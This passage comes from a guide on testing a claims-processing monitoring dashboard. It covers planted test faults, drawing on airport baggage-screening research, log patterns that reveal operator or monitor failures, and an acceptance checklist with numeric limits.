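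However, the scores overstated screeners' performance, because screeners found a higher share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests, where they found 79%. Some planted images look artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners look for threats in images from an airport and found that poor alignment made threats easier to spot, but it affected only about one image in six. They estimate that without it, the airport's overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so other differences between planted and real threats probably matter more.

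Rating one person reliably takes many planted events. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that took 214 images on average. The number needed rose as average scores approached 90%, because nearly everyone did well. The airport planted images in about 2.9% of bags, so the average screener saw 345 in six months. If the claims company plants two faults a week for each operator, it needs almost a year to reach 100 per operator. Its planted faults are therefore better for judging the display than individuals, since ten operators would together give 160 responses in eight weeks.

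Planted events also change how people respond. In two laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe added enough planted targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read each image, which took the same amount of work. In the more realistic experiment, planted targets raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, without a convincing gain in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. The participants were young adults looking for blurred discs, not radiologists reading mammograms, but the result suggests that planted faults may make operators more likely to intervene without improving their ability to tell when they should.

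Each planted event also takes time from real work, and operators may come to assume that any odd alert is a test. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk, that screeners may wrongly think a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted image. The claims company has to make sure that a planted fault never delays a real payment, and that a real fault during a planted one still reaches the operator.

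### Finding failures in the logs

Between planted tests, the company can use its ordinary records. For every change of colour, the log should contain the time, the operator's first action, the time of that action and the true state of the system once someone has established it. Different failures leave different patterns:

| Failure | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The light is almost always amber | Amber for, say, 70% of the month, few responses to it, and about as many errors in amber periods as in green ones |
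| Operators acknowledge red without acting | A click within two seconds, no correction afterwards, and a fault that continues |
| Operators no longer believe red | Responses to red become slower or rarer over several weeks, while most reds turn out to be false |
| Operators don't trust green | They open the raw data as often during green as during amber |
| Amber is ambiguous | Different operators respond to the same amber message in different ways |
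| The threshold is too strict | Customers or auditors report faults that occurred while the light was green |
| The monitor is stuck | A long green period with identical readings, and no change when someone feeds it a known fault |

The right share of time in amber varies by system, so the company should compare the actual share with the one it predicted when it set the thresholds. If it predicted 5% and the actual share is 40%, either the agents are worse than expected or the threshold triggers amber too easily. The company can distinguish these by comparing error rates in amber and green periods. If agents make errors in 4% of claims during amber periods and 1% during green ones, amber still indicates a higher risk of error, and the agents may need attention. If the rate is 1% in both, the threshold or the measure is wrong.

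As with any error count, the rate for green periods has to come from checks on a random sample.

### Acceptance checklist

The limits below are examples for the claims dashboard. The company should set its own limits before seeing any results, based on the consequences of a missed fault and of an unnecessary intervention. A display that fails any of the first nine checks goes back to the designer. The last three checks can begin only after the display is in use.

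| Check | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Degraded states acted on | Correct action in 59 of 59 independent trials |
| First unannounced fault | At least 14 of 15 operators act correctly, counted separately from later faults |
| Time to correct action | At least 95% of all faults corrected within five minutes, with no response counted as late |
| Unnecessary interventions | No more than one per operator per shift at the fault rate expected in use |
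| Sensitivity | d′ of person and monitor together higher than that of the monitor alone |
| Stopped data feed | Display leaves green within 60 seconds in every trial, and at least 14 of 15 operators report it |
| Wrong readings from the monitor | Share of operators who notice is on record, and a scheduled check finds the fault within a day |
| Colour vision | Every colour-deficient participant names every state correctly |
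| Alert load | Six alerts an hour or fewer on average, and more than ten in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods |
| Reds acknowledged without action | Fewer than 5% of real reds in the first three months |
| Time in amber | Within five percentage points of the predicted share, with more errors in amber periods than in green ones |
| Planted faults | Response rate after six months no more than ten percentage points below the rate in the acceptance test |
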